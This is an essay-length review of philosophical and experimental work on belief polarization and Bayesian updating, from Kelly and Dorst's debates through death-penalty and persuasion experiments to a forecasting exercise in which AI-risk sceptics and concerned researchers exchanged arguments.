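By that standard, McWilliams's verdict fits some people better than others. A casual reader of one newspaper article may have no easy way to find out what is wrong with it. But in a long public dispute, the main objections to each side's favourite arguments are usually in print, so a specialist who hasn't looked at them is more like the man with the magazine.

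McWilliams also argues in *Affective polarization, evidence, and evidentialism* that if the stricter standard is wrong, and only the evidence people actually have counts, then evidentialism gives no grounds for condemning beliefs that come from one-sided searching. Since those beliefs still seem unjustified, evidentialism may not be a complete account of justification.

Nobody in this debate thinks that people should examine all evidence equally closely. Westfall points out that if a friend you know to be kind does something kind, it would be neurotic to spend hours looking for other explanations, whereas an apparently unkind act deserves a second look. People have to rely on their prior opinions to decide what to examine closely, and how well this works depends on whether those opinions are justified. Westfall is willing to give up the principle that the order in which evidence arrives should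 not affect what it is reasonable to believe, at least for people with limited time. Kelly keeps the principle by counting every discovered flaw as new evidence, which means that two people almost never have the same evidence, and that merely thinking about a study changes the evidence one has.

Myers argues in *Virtuous and Vicious Selective Scrutiny* (2021) that Kelly's defence covers only some of the people who scrutinize the other side's evidence more closely. Scrutiny is virtuous if there is a real possibility that the evidence will lower the person's confidence, and vicious if they have already made up their mind and the scrutiny is only a formality. Vicious scrutiny shares the faults of dogmatism, including a kind of self-predictability, because the person can tell which evidence they will reject knowing only which side it supports.

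People are poor judges of whether they gave an argument a fair chance, but the example of Clara suggests a check. If half of all studies are flawed, someone in her position who examines opposing studies honestly should find no flaw in 39% of them, and should lose confidence each time that happens. The share depends on how good the studies are, but a person who has examined dozens of opposing arguments without ever losing confidence has probably not examined them fairly.

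### Whether knowing about the bias should lower confidence

Westfall rejects Kelly's qualification too. A student might learn about the social causes of crime from professors who study them, and never read the racist forums that dispute what they teach. Westfall thinks the student's beliefs are better for hearing only one side, and sees no reason to hold them less firmly. The same goes for someone who learns that they have looked for mistakes only in a relative's arguments against vaccines. In Westfall's view, justification depends on how good the evidence and the sources are, which nobody can tell from the fact of polarization. Begby, in *From Belief Polarization to Echo Chambers* (2022), similarly argues that polarization need not reflect any individual's irrationality, although the echo chambers it helps to produce may be bad for society.

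People on the other side could say the same about themselves. Westfall answers that in many cases they would be wrong, because their evidence supports their view less well than they think, and that they should therefore lower their confidence. If they have responded well to their evidence, they are unlucky but not unreasonable.

This is persuasive about vaccines, where ample independent evidence shows which sources to trust. It is less helpful when two well-informed groups disagree and each has grounds for taking the other seriously. Neither group can use its own judgments of plausibility to settle whether those judgments are justified, and in that position Kelly's advice to be less confident seems sound. Westfall leaves room for this conclusion, but would base it on the general problem of disagreement among equals and not on polarization.

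### Predicting one's own change of mind

Dorst also disagrees with Kelly about people who know they are examining only one side, but for a different reason. Clara, in the second row of the table, knows this about herself and cannot expect her opinion to drift in either direction. Neither can anyone who follows the standard Bayesian rules. Yet people can often predict which way their opinions will move.

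One of Dorst's examples is the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who in 1961 was choosing between Oxford and Harvard for graduate school. Most students at Oxford accepted the distinction between statements that are true by definition and statements that are true because of how the world is, while most at Harvard rejected it. Cohen had no opinion. Choosing Oxford gave him no evidence about who was right, but it let him predict that he would come to accept the distinction.

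A second example doesn't require knowing which side a person will join. Dorst imagines that Nathan is 50% confident that abortion is wrong, 50% confident that guns increase safety, and sees the two claims as unrelated. He is therefore 50% confident that the claims are both true or both false. But he is about to get involved in politics, where most people accept both or reject both. Suppose he sees a 40% chance that he will become at least 70% confident that both are true, and a 40% chance that he will become at least 70% confident that both are false. Then he must expect his confidence that they are both true or both false to average at least 56%.

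Nathan could avoid the problem by suspecting a connection between the claims from the start. Dorst replies that the argument works whatever connection Nathan begins with, as long as he doesn't expect to come to see the claims as less correlated than he does now. Dorst thinks this condition obviously holds. But learning often does reduce correlation. If two sealed envelopes probably contain cards of the same colour, their contents are correlated for someone who hasn't opened them. Once that person has opened both, they know the colours, so no correlation remains. The example is therefore convincing only for people who, like Nathan, start out seeing no connection.

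### How ambiguous evidence could produce drift

Dorst proves that a person's expected posterior must equal their prior if two assumptions hold. One is that they expect the update to make their beliefs more accurate and their decisions better. The other is that a rational person is always certain which opinions are rational. Dorst keeps the first assumption and rejects the second. Dorst calls evidence *ambiguous* when it is rational to be unsure how one should respond to it.

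The main example is a word puzzle. Haley has seven seconds to decide whether a string such as P_A_ET can be completed to make an English word (here, "planet"). The string she sees is chosen by a fair coin toss, and can be completed if the coin landed heads but not if it landed tails. When there is a word, she finds it half the time.

If Haley finds a word, she knows the string has a solution. If she doesn't, she may wonder whether she is missing something obvious. Dorst suggests that strings with a solution look subtly more word-like, and that Haley should respond to this even though she can't be sure she has detected it. The table compares her confidence that the coin landed heads in a standard Bayesian model and in Dorst's.

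| What happens | Chance | Standard model | Dorst's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is no word | 1/2 | 33% | 33% |
| There is a word, but she misses it | 1/4 | 33% | 67% |
| There is a word, and she finds it | 1/4 | 100% | 100% |
| Average | | 50% | 58% |

In Dorst's model, Haley is never further from the truth than in the standard model, and she is closer to it when she misses a word. This improvement occurs only when the coin landed heads, so it raises her average confidence in heads to 58%, which she can work out in advance.

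Now suppose she solves hundreds of these puzzles, each with its own coin. At the start, she is about 50% confident that more than half the coins will land heads. By the end, her confidence that a given coin landed heads averages about 58%, so she must be almost certain that more than half landed heads. Thomas, who sees a word only when his coin lands *tails*, becomes almost certain of the opposite, and both could have predicted this outcome.

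Dorst needs a weaker standard of rationality for the long series than for the single puzzle. At the start, Haley would not want her later self to make her decisions, because she expects that self to be confidently wrong about half the time. Dorst therefore has her forget each string after finishing it, and requires only that each step improve her accuracy about how the puzzles and coins turned out. Each step meets this standard even though the series as a whole misleads her. Dorst concedes that readers might reasonably reject the weaker standard, and conjectures that the result would disappear if each step also had to improve her accuracy about which opinions are rational.

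Searching a study for flaws works similarly. Someone who finds a flaw knows how to interpret it, while someone who doesn't can't be sure they haven't missed one. People tend to be better at finding flaws in arguments they disagree with, so if they want to be accurate, those are often the best ones to examine. In Dorst's simulations, two groups started at 50% on a claim and always examined whichever study they expected to improve their accuracy more. The group that was better at finding flaws in studies against the claim ended at about 60% on average, and the other at about 39%.

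### The experiment

Dorst tested the word puzzle on 250 people recruited online, and excluded 25 who failed attention checks. Each remaining participant judged four coin tosses. Some tried to solve word puzzles, which had a solution only if the coin landed heads for one group, and only if it landed tails for the other. The rest saw a marble drawn from an urn. For one group, the urn held one black marble and one of another colour if the coin landed heads, and no black marbles if it landed tails. For the other group, this was reversed. A black marble showed how the coin had landed, while any other marble was weak evidence whose strength participants could calculate exactly. Dorst included the marble draws to check whether people polarize simply because they under-react to weak evidence.

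| Average final confidence in heads | Strong evidence possible on heads | Strong evidence possible on tails | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word puzzles | 57.7% | 36.3% | 21 |
| Marbles | 54.6% | 48.1% | 6 |

The word puzzles drove the two groups much further apart than the marbles did, and participants' beliefs became more accurate overall. So weak evidence alone probably doesn't explain the effect. But the experiment doesn't show that the participants responded rationally or even, as Dorst notes, that they could have predicted how their own beliefs would shift.

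An ordinary Bayesian who underestimated her own skill would get a similar result. If Haley thought she would find only a third of the words, a failed search would lower her confidence only to 40%. If she in fact found half of them, her average confidence would be 55%. She would not have broken any Bayesian rule, because she would not have expected this average.

Dorst's mechanism also predicts that people who miss a word will be more confident that their string has a solution than people whose string has none. Among participants who said they had found nothing, average confidence was 42% and 39% respectively, a difference small enough to be chance. Dorst then counted everyone who was less than 100% confident as not having found a word, which was not part of the original plan. The averages became 52% and 45%, a statistically significant difference. But many participants who said they had found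 a word were less than 100% confident, so the second comparison probably includes people who had found one. The evidence that people respond to subtle hints is therefore weak.

### Objections to Dorst's account

Westfall argues that the asymmetry in Dorst's model runs the wrong way for the kind of scrutiny Kelly describes, because finding a flaw is clear evidence against a study and finding none is ambiguous evidence in its favour. This would be a problem if people mainly examined studies they agreed with. But when Clara examines a study against deterrence, finding a flaw is clear evidence for her side and finding none is ambiguous evidence against it, as Dorst's model requires.

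The model has a more serious problem. If rational people can be unsure which opinions are rational, they can sometimes rationally hold an opinion while suspecting that they should hold a different one. Philosophers call this mismatch *epistemic akrasia*, and many think it is always irrational. Dorst (2018) accepts moderate forms of it in *Higher-Order Uncertainty*. Yet one of Dorst's motives for defending polarization is that nobody can coherently say "guns decrease safety, but it is irrational for me to believe that". The account therefore needs a principled line between tolerable and intolerable mismatches.

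*Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization*, a post on the forum LessWrong, defends the standard Bayesian view. Haley either notices that a string looks word-like or doesn't. Before the puzzle starts, she can estimate how likely she is to notice this when there is a word and when there isn't. She then knows how to respond in either case, and the predictable drift disappears. The post concludes that people who drift anyway have made a mistake somewhere.

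A reader's comment on the post describes a bet that exploits the drift. Using the figures in the table, Haley would sell a ticket that pays $1 on heads for 50 cents before the search, and one that pays $1 on tails for about 42 cents on average afterwards. Someone who bought both would pay 92 cents on average for a guaranteed dollar. This is consistent with Dorst's proof that Haley cannot be led into a certain loss, which covers only bets whose terms are fixed in advance. Here the second price depends on how her search goes, and when there is no word the buyer pays about $1.17 and loses money. Still, Haley would lose about 8 cents a round on average, and she could work that out beforehand.

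The dispute is over how much Haley can learn from her own reactions. In Dorst's model, her confidence rises to 67% only when there is a word that she has missed. If she could be sure that she had reacted rationally, she could conclude from the rise that there was a word. Dorst replies that she can't rule out having reacted irrationally.

That is a reasonable reply for a single puzzle. But if someone told Haley the answer after each one, she would soon learn that only a third of her failed searches had involved a real word. She could then set her confidence at 33% whenever she found nothing, and her average confidence would return to 50%. Dorst's defence is therefore more plausible where people rarely find out whether they were right, as with forecasts of a catastrophe decades away, though these are also the cases where people are least able to discover that they have drifted.

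## Experiments on people given the same evidence

Psychologists have known since the 1970s how to get people with opposing opinions to say that the same evidence strengthened their views. It is less clear how often their beliefs actually move apart, and whether people are updating correctly when this happens. To judge whether they are, experimenters need to know what each participant thought the evidence would mean before seeing it, and early experimenters did not ask.

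### The death penalty experiment

Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, recruited 48 undergraduates with strong views on the death penalty. Half supported it and thought it deterred murder, and half opposed it and doubted that it did. All of them read about two studies the researchers had made up, one supporting deterrence and one against it.

Participants read a short summary of the first study, then a fuller account with details of the method and objections from critics. After each, they rated how much their belief in deterrence had changed, on a scale from −8 to +8. They then did the same for the second study. Some read the supporting study first and others the opposing one.

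By the end, supporters said they believed in deterrence more than at the start and opponents said they believed in it less, whichever study came first. After the first study alone, both groups moved in the direction of its finding, but each moved further when the finding agreed with its view. Alice and Bob behave the same way in Jern and colleagues' network with expert opinion, with one exception: supporters who read the opposing study second became slightly more confident, while the network implies that they should have become less confident. Lord and colleagues did not report how much individual answers varied, so this could be chance.

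Participants also rated how well the researchers had carried out each study and how convincing it was. Supporters and opponents differed by about 2.5 points on a 17-point scale, with each group preferring the study that agreed with it, and in written comments they found more faults in the other one. (People also spend longer examining arguments they disagree with, as Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, later found.)

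Lord and colleagues did not object to these lopsided ratings. They pointed out that anyone who hears of a herbal cure for cancer is right to be suspicious of the research. In their view, the participants' "sin" was using the remaining evidence to strengthen the same opinion that had led them to discount a study. Lord and colleagues called this *biased assimilation*, and many later psychologists have used the term for irrational polarization in general.

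### One contained accident, two conclusions

A single piece of evidence can also polarize people. In an experiment that Scott Plous published in 1991, supporters and opponents of nuclear power read identical descriptions of a real breakdown that the safeguards had contained. Both groups became more certain of their original views about whether nuclear power is safe.

Jern and colleagues suggest that the two groups may have had different general views of technology. Supporters may have expected occasional breakdowns even in a safe plant, and opponents may have taken any breakdown as a sign of danger. For example, suppose everyone agrees that safeguards contain 99% of breakdowns in a safe plant and 60% in an unsafe one, and that an unsafe plant has a 30% chance of a breakdown in any year. A supporter thinks safe plants break down just as often. For her, a contained breakdown is 1.65 times as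 likely if the plant is safe, so her confidence in its safety rises from 80% to 87%. An opponent thinks safe plants have only a 5% chance of a breakdown in any year. For him, a contained breakdown is about 0.28 times as likely if the plant is safe, so his confidence falls from 20% to 6%.

Plous's parallel study of nuclear deterrence gives this explanation some support. People who favoured deterrence mostly commented on the safeguards, and people who opposed it mostly commented on the malfunction. Benoît and Dubra add that most participants already knew about the false alarm, so similar evidence may have formed their opinions. But the participants wrote their comments after reading about the false alarm in the experiment, and someone defending a fixed opinion would have picked out the same facts.

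### Reported change and measured change

A person can say that evidence has strengthened their opinion without holding it any more strongly than before. Researchers can check this by asking the same question about the belief itself before and after people see the evidence. Benoît and Dubra list three teams that used both this method and people's own reports of how much they had changed: Miller and colleagues, Munro and Ditto, and Kuhn and Lao. All three found polarization in the self-reports but none when they compared people's answers before and after.

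Benoît and Dubra are unsure how to explain this discrepancy. Perhaps people who are asked how two studies affected them just report which one they liked. But before-and-after questions can also miss real changes. A supporter who starts at the top of a 7-point scale can't move any higher, and these experiments often recruit people with strong opinions. The discrepancy still makes Lord and colleagues' result weaker evidence of polarization than its fame suggests, because that result came entirely from the changes people reported.

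Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, also distinguish people with a moderate opinion who become more extreme from people with no opinion who adopt a moderate one. Earlier researchers had counted the two changes together. Kuhn and Lao regard only the first as polarization, and found that it occurred, but infrequently. The second may explain much of the change in the Kavanaugh polls that Freeborn and colleagues discuss, since the combined rise in belief in Ford and in Kavanaugh equals the fall in the share of people who were unsure.

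Polarization also seems to depend on the topic. In four studies, Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found polarization in the changes of view that participants reported on the death penalty, generally stronger among people with extreme views. On affirmative action, some participants moved further towards their own side, but others moved away from it and offset them. Miller and colleagues had no convincing explanation, but suggested that participants may have been less familiar with the detailed arguments about affirmative action. Benoît and Dubra's theory predicts this difference, since it holds that a population should polarize only on evidence similar to what formed its opinions. The studies give the theory only modest support, though, because nobody measured how familiar the arguments were.

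Later accounts have sometimes overstated the early findings. In Darley and Gross's experiment with the film of a schoolchild, participants rated the child on eight qualities, and the two groups polarized on only four. Benoît and Dubra complain that almost every paper citing the experiment leaves out the other four.

These experiments also show that ratings of evidence can be a poor guide to belief. In a 1987 experiment by the psychologist Ziva Kunda, women who drank a lot of coffee were less convinced than other women by an article linking coffee to a serious disease. When the article described the disease as harmless, the two groups found it equally convincing. But in both versions, heavy coffee drinkers put their own chance of developing the disease about 30% higher than light drinkers did, so they apparently believed the threatening article even though they rated it less convincing.

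### Larger persuasion experiments

More recent studies have used larger samples and randomly varied which side the evidence supports. Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, ran three such experiments. In the first, participants read about a study comparing gun laws with gun-related deaths and injuries across US states. The description of the method was the same in both versions, but one said that states with stricter laws had lower rates of death and injury, and the other said that they had higher rates.

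The second experiment used videos about the minimum wage. Videos in favour of a higher minimum raised the wage that Democrats wanted by about $1.50 an hour and the wage that Republicans wanted by about 80 cents. Videos against a higher minimum lowered it by about $1.40 for Democrats and $1.05 for Republicans. As in Coppock's flat-tax experiment, members of both parties moved in the same direction.

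The third experiment followed Lord and colleagues' procedure with nearly 700 people. Each participant read two reports on the death penalty, but each report was randomly assigned to support deterrence, oppose it or be inconclusive. Before and after reading, participants rated their belief on a scale from 1 (very certain that the death penalty does not reduce crime) to 7 (very certain that it does). The table shows how much each report changed their ratings, after adjusting for their earlier views and other characteristics.

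| Group | Each study for deterrence | Each study against deterrence |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | +0.30 | −0.18 |
| Moderates | +0.16 | −0.36 |
| Conservatives | +0.11 | −0.50 |
| People with extreme initial attitudes | +0.15 | −0.31 |
| People with less extreme initial attitudes | +0.25 | −0.24 |

No group moved against the evidence, although several of the increases are small enough to be due to chance. Conservatives were the most inclined to believe in deterrence, and each study against it lowered their belief by half a point. Attitudes to the death penalty itself changed less, by under 0.3 points per study in every group.

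In the 1979 experiment, Lord and colleagues' participants reacted more strongly to the study they agreed with, which left the two groups further apart after reading both. In these figures, by contrast, conservatives reacted more to studies against deterrence, and liberals more to studies for it. The estimates are imprecise, and people near one end of a scale have more room to move towards the other. The estimates also assume that a study has the same effect whatever the other report found, so they could miss a reaction specific to mixed pairs, the only case in which Alice and Bob polarize.

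Guess and Coppock looked for backlash, where people's views move in the opposite direction to the evidence, in many subgroups across the three experiments. They found one possible case, on one measure, among people who cared little about gun control, and it disappeared once they corrected for the number of comparisons. *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)* lists eight corrections to the article, none of which changes its conclusion.

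The most widely cited case of backlash has also held up poorly. In 2010, the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported that conservatives who read a correction about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction became more likely to believe that Iraq had possessed them just before the 2003 invasion. Benoît and Dubra point out that the correction mentioned chemical weapons that Iraq had once owned, while the question asked partly about Iraq's ability to make more. When Nyhan and Reifler used a plainer correction and question in a follow-up, the effect did not appear. They also offered other explanations, including that fewer Republicans still believed by then that Iraq had possessed the weapons.

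Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter later tested corrections on many more political statements. According to *the backfire effect is elusive* (2018), a Mind Hacks blog post about their experiments, liberals moved significantly towards the facts on 85% of issues, moderates on 96% and conservatives on 83%. No group moved significantly away from the facts on any issue.

When people read the same evidence in an experiment, they usually shift their views in the same direction but still disagree. Different priors are enough to explain this. Polarization needs a further explanation, but it seems to be less common in experiments. However, results from a survey that takes a few minutes may not apply well to disputes that last for years, especially among specialists who have already read most of the evidence.

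### Experiments that supply the background beliefs

In a real dispute, researchers can only guess what people assume about the evidence. Jern and colleagues avoided this guesswork by inventing a medical problem and telling participants what they needed to know. A patient has one of four diseases. L1 and L2 belong to one class, and Y1 and Y2 belong to another. The treatment depends only on the class, so the class is the disputed question and the particular disease is the second unknown. A test names the right disease 70% of the time and each of the wrong ones 10% of the time.

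Suppose one doctor gives L1, L2, Y1 and Y2 probabilities of 5%, 30%, 40% and 25%, and so is 65% confident that the disease is in class Y. A second doctor gives them 40%, 25%, 5% and 30%, and so is 35% confident of class Y. Two tests on the patient then give conflicting results.

| Test results | First doctor's belief in class Y | Second doctor's belief in class Y |
|---|---|---|
| L1 and Y1 | 65% → 82% | 35% → 18% |
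| L2 and Y2 | 65% → 50% | 35% → 50% |
| Class L and class Y, no disease named | 65% → 65% | 35% → 35% |

In the first row, at least one of the tests must be wrong. The first doctor thinks Y1 is eight times as likely as L1, so she mostly discounts the L1 result and becomes more confident of class Y. The second doctor becomes more confident of class L by the same reasoning. In the second row, each doctor thinks the more likely of the two named diseases is the one in their less favoured class, and they end up in agreement.

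By Bayes' rule, 82% is the correct answer for the first doctor, even though she used her opinion to discount a result and then used the remaining evidence to strengthen that opinion. Lord and colleagues called this a sin. Ignoring the L1 result entirely would have been a mistake, because the Y1 result alone would take her to 90%. Jern and colleagues suggest that people in the death penalty study may have made this mistake. If so, they were right to become more confident but became too confident.

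Jern and colleagues recruited 417 people online and showed each a chart of how common the four diseases were. Participants stated their confidence about the class, saw two conflicting test results, and stated their confidence again. The results should have made people more certain in the polarization condition, less certain in the moderation condition, and neither in the control condition. Before giving their second answer, some participants also had to say which test was more likely to be right.

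Among people who had to make this choice, 43% grew more certain in the polarization condition, compared with 22% in the control condition. In the moderation condition, 63% grew less certain, compared with 39% in the control condition. Participants therefore took the background information into account, although the 43% and 22% figures come from groups of only 54 and 53 people.

Without the forced choice, the most common response in the polarization condition, at 40%, was to grow less certain. People in that condition were still more likely to grow more certain than those in the control condition, where 20% did. Jern and colleagues call this "qualified support" for their account, which seems fair. The experiment shows that the right background beliefs can make polarization more likely, and that many people treat conflicting results as a reason for doubt even when they shouldn't.

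Gelpí, León-Villagrá and colleagues (2025) repeated the forced-choice version in *Resource-rational belief revision can mitigate as well as amplify polarization*, with 314 American adults, about twice as many people as in the earlier study. They registered their plan in advance. In the polarization condition, 44.8% grew more certain, compared with 30.5% in the control condition. In the moderation condition, 52.7% grew less certain, compared with 27.6%.

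Gelpí and colleagues also measured how much people's certainty changed, using a 200-point scale. Certainty in the moderation condition fell by 32 points relative to the control condition. In the polarization condition it rose by only 2 points, which could easily be chance. Participants polarized less than they would have if they had followed Bayes' rule.

To explain this, Gelpí and colleagues compared people's answers with those of simulated reasoners that could consider only a limited number of possibilities at once. People's answers best matched a reasoner that tracked just two, which often misses the disease that best explains the results and on average changes its beliefs too little. Gelpí and colleagues suggest that this could help explain why polarization is hard to produce in experiments. The findings also make it harder to explain real polarization by careful reasoning about a second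 unknown, because participants made little use of the relevant probabilities when they should have grown more certain, even with those probabilities on a chart in front of them.

In a second experiment with 1,206 people, Gelpí and colleagues added a motive for bias. Participants read about a problem in their home state, such as acidic lakes or a crop pest. Half also read that one of the two possible kinds of cause would raise their taxes by 5%. This group said the outcome would affect them more, but the tax had no detectable overall effect on how they responded to the test results. Politics had more influence on people's initial beliefs. Liberals and moderates began with more confidence that human activity had caused the acidity, whichever cause the chart favoured, while conservatives leaned neither way. However, an imaginary tax is a weak motive, and the political comparison was not part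 of the original plan.

### When people learn what others think

In *Diverging Opinions*, Andreoni and Mylovanov (2012) had 48 students play a game in which disagreement should grow even though everyone starts with the same beliefs. The computer picked one of four urns, each with two compartments. One compartment held mostly red or mostly green balls, and the other held mostly black or mostly white, always in a ratio of three to one. Students bet on which of two groups the urn belonged to.

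| Urn | First compartment | Second compartment | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Mostly green | Mostly white | 1 |
| B | Mostly red | Mostly black | 1 |
| C | Mostly green | Mostly black | 2 |
| D | Mostly red | Mostly white | 2 |

Each student first saw one private draw from the red and green compartment. This draw alone gives no information about the group, since each group has one mostly red urn and one mostly green one. Everyone then saw 14 public draws, which in some rounds all came from the black and white compartment. If the first is white, a student who privately saw green should be 62.5% confident of group 1, and a student who saw red should be 37.5% confident. After a second white ball, they should be at 70% and 30%. More white balls will move them towards 75% and 25%, but no further, because they would need more red and green draws to learn whose private draw was misleading.

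The students' bets moved apart roughly as predicted. Also as predicted, students disagreed less often when the public draws came from both compartments. Chance decided what each student saw privately, and nobody cared which urn it was, so loyalty to an existing opinion cannot explain the pattern.

At the end of each game, the students learned the total number of bets on each group and could bet once more. The totals contained enough information to bring the students into agreement, because they reflected six private draws instead of one. But in 9 of 24 games, some students still disagreed. On average, students gave their own earlier bets more than twice the weight of other people's, even though the majority had picked the right group in 21 of the 24 games.

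Most of this excess weight came from about a fifth of the students. They had favoured one group after the private draw alone, when they had no reason to, and then gave their own bets about ten times the weight of anyone else's. The remaining students gave their own bets only slightly more weight, and that difference could be due to chance. The students therefore had good reason to diverge after the public draws, but a minority kept the disagreement going by discounting what the others knew. That minority may have thought the others bet carelessly, and some of them did, but this doesn't justify discounting their bets so heavily when the majority was usually right.

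### Trust in climate scientists

In *Rational Irrationality*, Cook and Lewandowsky (2016) studied a real dispute in which the second unknown is whether to trust the source. They told representative samples of Australians and Americans about the scientific consensus that humans are causing global warming. In Australia, supporters of free markets increased their acceptance of human-caused warming by more than opponents did, which narrowed the gap. In the United States, the information raised most people's estimates of how much scientists agree, but strong supporters of unregulated markets lowered their estimates and became less accepting of human-caused warming.

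Cook and Lewandowsky fitted a Bayesian network to the answers and traced this contrary updating to a small number of American conservatives who actively distrusted climate scientists. To become less convinced of human-caused warming after scientists announce a consensus, a person must think the announcement more likely if humans are not causing it than if they are. Ordinary distrust is not enough, because someone who thinks scientists would announce a consensus whatever the facts were assigns the announcement a likelihood ratio of 1 and should ignore it.

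A few people may really believe that. But Cook and Lewandowsky fitted the network to the same answers it was meant to explain, so the fit shows only that some set of Bayesian beliefs could have produced those answers. It doesn't show that people held those beliefs beforehand or had good reasons for them.

This kind of distrust can grow even among people who have no wish to protect an opinion. In *Knowledge through social networks*, Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2024) simulated people who care only about accuracy and judge a source by how plausible its claims seem to them. If such a person hears that the Earth is flat, they become very slightly more inclined to believe it and much less inclined to trust the speaker. Everyone in the simulation started at 50% on a single claim. In some populations, some people became more than 99.9% sure that it was true while others became just as sure that it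 was false. This never happened when people trusted every source to the same moderate degree and did not talk to each other. Earlier experiments have found that real people also judge sources by the plausibility of what they say.

### Telling bias from correct updating

Researchers could learn more about a group that polarizes by asking its members, before they see any results, how likely each possible result would be if the claim were true and if it were false. Bayes' rule then gives the belief each person should reach, given their answers and starting belief. For example, Alice should rise from 80% to 88% on mixed results only if she thinks they are about 1.8 times as likely if the death penalty deters crime as if it doesn't. If the death penalty supporters in Lord and colleagues' study had given a ratio of 1 or less and still grown more confident, they would probably have made a mistake.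 The question has to cover both studies together, because the pair can have implications that neither study has alone.

This method tests whether people change their beliefs as their own view of the evidence implies, but it can't show whether that view is reasonable. Someone may have adopted slanted likelihoods long before the experiment. A person who departs from their stated likelihoods may have spotted a real flaw while reading, which Kelly would count as new evidence. Many people are also bad at giving such numbers. Gelpí and colleagues' participants put the likelier class of disease at 72% on average, when the chart showed 65%.

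Measuring people's beliefs about the second unknown in advance tests a more specific explanation, such as the one based on what people think the experts believe. But even if their answers fit the explanation, people may have adopted the background belief because it protects their opinion. Jern and colleagues and Andreoni and Mylovanov removed this doubt, in different ways, by assigning the background belief at random. Their experiments show that a second unknown can cause people to diverge, but cannot show that it has done so in a real dispute.

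Guess and Coppock randomized which side the evidence favoured while keeping the method the same, which shows how the direction of a finding affects people's responses. This design can reveal people who grow more confident whatever they read, a response that is hard to defend. It can also reveal people who rate the same method as worse when they dislike the result. They may not be biased, since a well-founded opinion is a reason to trust an opposing study less. To tell whether people discount unwelcome studies too heavily, researchers would have to ask participants how likely each study is to be unsound, because Bayes' rule can't be applied to a rating on a 17-point scale.

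The remaining test is to look for predictable drift, and it doesn't require the researcher to know anything about the second unknown. Suppose people who are 80% confident of deterrence are about to read two studies. They expect a 40% chance that both will support deterrence, a 40% chance of a split and a 20% chance that both will oppose it. Researchers then choose the results at random and find that such people end up at 90%, 85% and 75% in the three cases. Weighted by the chances they gave, the average is

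0.4 × 90% + 0.4 × 85% + 0.2 × 75% = 85%

which is five points above where they started. No background theory could justify this under the standard Bayesian rules. Lord and colleagues' experiment could not have detected such a drift, because every participant read a mixed pair.

The average must use the participants' own expectations of what the studies would find. If researchers used the real frequencies instead, people who had misjudged them would seem to drift even though they had updated correctly. Finding drift would show that something had gone wrong, but not whether people had misread the studies, misremembered their earlier opinion or given careless probabilities. Dorst would also deny that drift is always irrational, so to persuade everyone, researchers would have to use evidence that leaves no doubt about how to respond to it, such as draws from an urn.

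## What happened when concerned and sceptical forecasters exchanged arguments about AI

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which specialists and generalists estimated the risks from various threats to humanity and tried to persuade each other. The generalists were *superforecasters*, people with excellent records on questions about world events, most of which resolve within a year or two. The median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did not materially move either side, a result they call puzzling if the participants were Bayesians, but less puzzling if people look for confirmation of their views when nobody will soon check their accuracy.

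The result is less puzzling than it sounds, because Bayesians can share evidence without getting any closer in log-odds. But some readers suspected the simpler explanation that the two sides had barely engaged with each other. In April and May 2023, the institute ran a smaller, more intensive exercise to test this.

### Who took part and what they did

For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI risk. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists who had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and stood out for the quality of their reasoning. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the exercise, suggested some of them as people who could explain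 the case for concern clearly.

Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an *existential catastrophe* by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year or the population below 1 million.

For eight weeks, participants argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each also had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they summarized each other's views and looked for questions whose answers might change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant. The sceptics also had extra reading on the case for concern, and most of them attended three sessions with experts on AI risk, so the exercise was a better test of whether the concerned group could persuade the sceptics than of whether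 the sceptics could persuade them.

### How far the two groups moved

| | Start | End | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned group, median | 25% | 20% | 0.75 |
| Sceptical group, median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 1.2 |
| Concerned group, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% | 0.79 |
| Sceptical group, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.85 |

The sceptics' median forecast rose slightly, while the concerned group's fell slightly. This is contrary updating, which no single likelihood ratio could have produced. The mean forecasts fell in both groups, roughly as they would have if the groups had shared a ratio of 0.8. With only 11 people in each group, a few forecasts can determine which pattern appears. Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them, while a sixth sceptic's estimate rose only because the original contained a typing error. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised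 them.

Much of this movement had little to do with the exchange of arguments. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, and three of the six concerned participants who became less worried said it was because governments and the public were starting to respond. Another cited a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans arrived. The study had no comparison group of forecasters who followed the same news without talking to the other side, so there is no way to tell how far the concerned group's median would have fallen without the exchange.

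### What a lack of movement implies

At the end of the exercise, the median concerned participant's odds of catastrophe were about 208 times the median sceptic's. The next table shows how shared evidence would change the estimates of people who start from those medians.

| Shared likelihood ratio for catastrophe | Concerned | Sceptical | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4% | 0.01% | 2.4 |
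| 1 | 20% | 0.12% | 19.9 |
| 1.5 | 27% | 0.18% | 27 |
| 10 | 71% | 1.2% | 70 |
| 830 | 99.5% | 50% | 50 |

Reassuring evidence quickly shrinks the gap in percentage points between the two groups, but alarming evidence widens it unless it is overwhelming. The groups would end up closer together than they are now only if the alarming evidence had a likelihood ratio above about 3,300, which would raise the sceptics' estimate past 80%.

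The table also shows why the same lack of movement can mean different things on the two sides. To rise by one percentage point, someone at 20% needs evidence with a ratio of only 1.06, while someone at 0.12% needs a ratio of 9.4. A sceptic could therefore find the arguments fairly strong, update correctly and still seem to have ignored them. A concerned participant who stays at 20% must think that everything new they heard had a combined ratio close to 1. (People who round to the nearest five points could overlook a ratio of up to about 1.15.)

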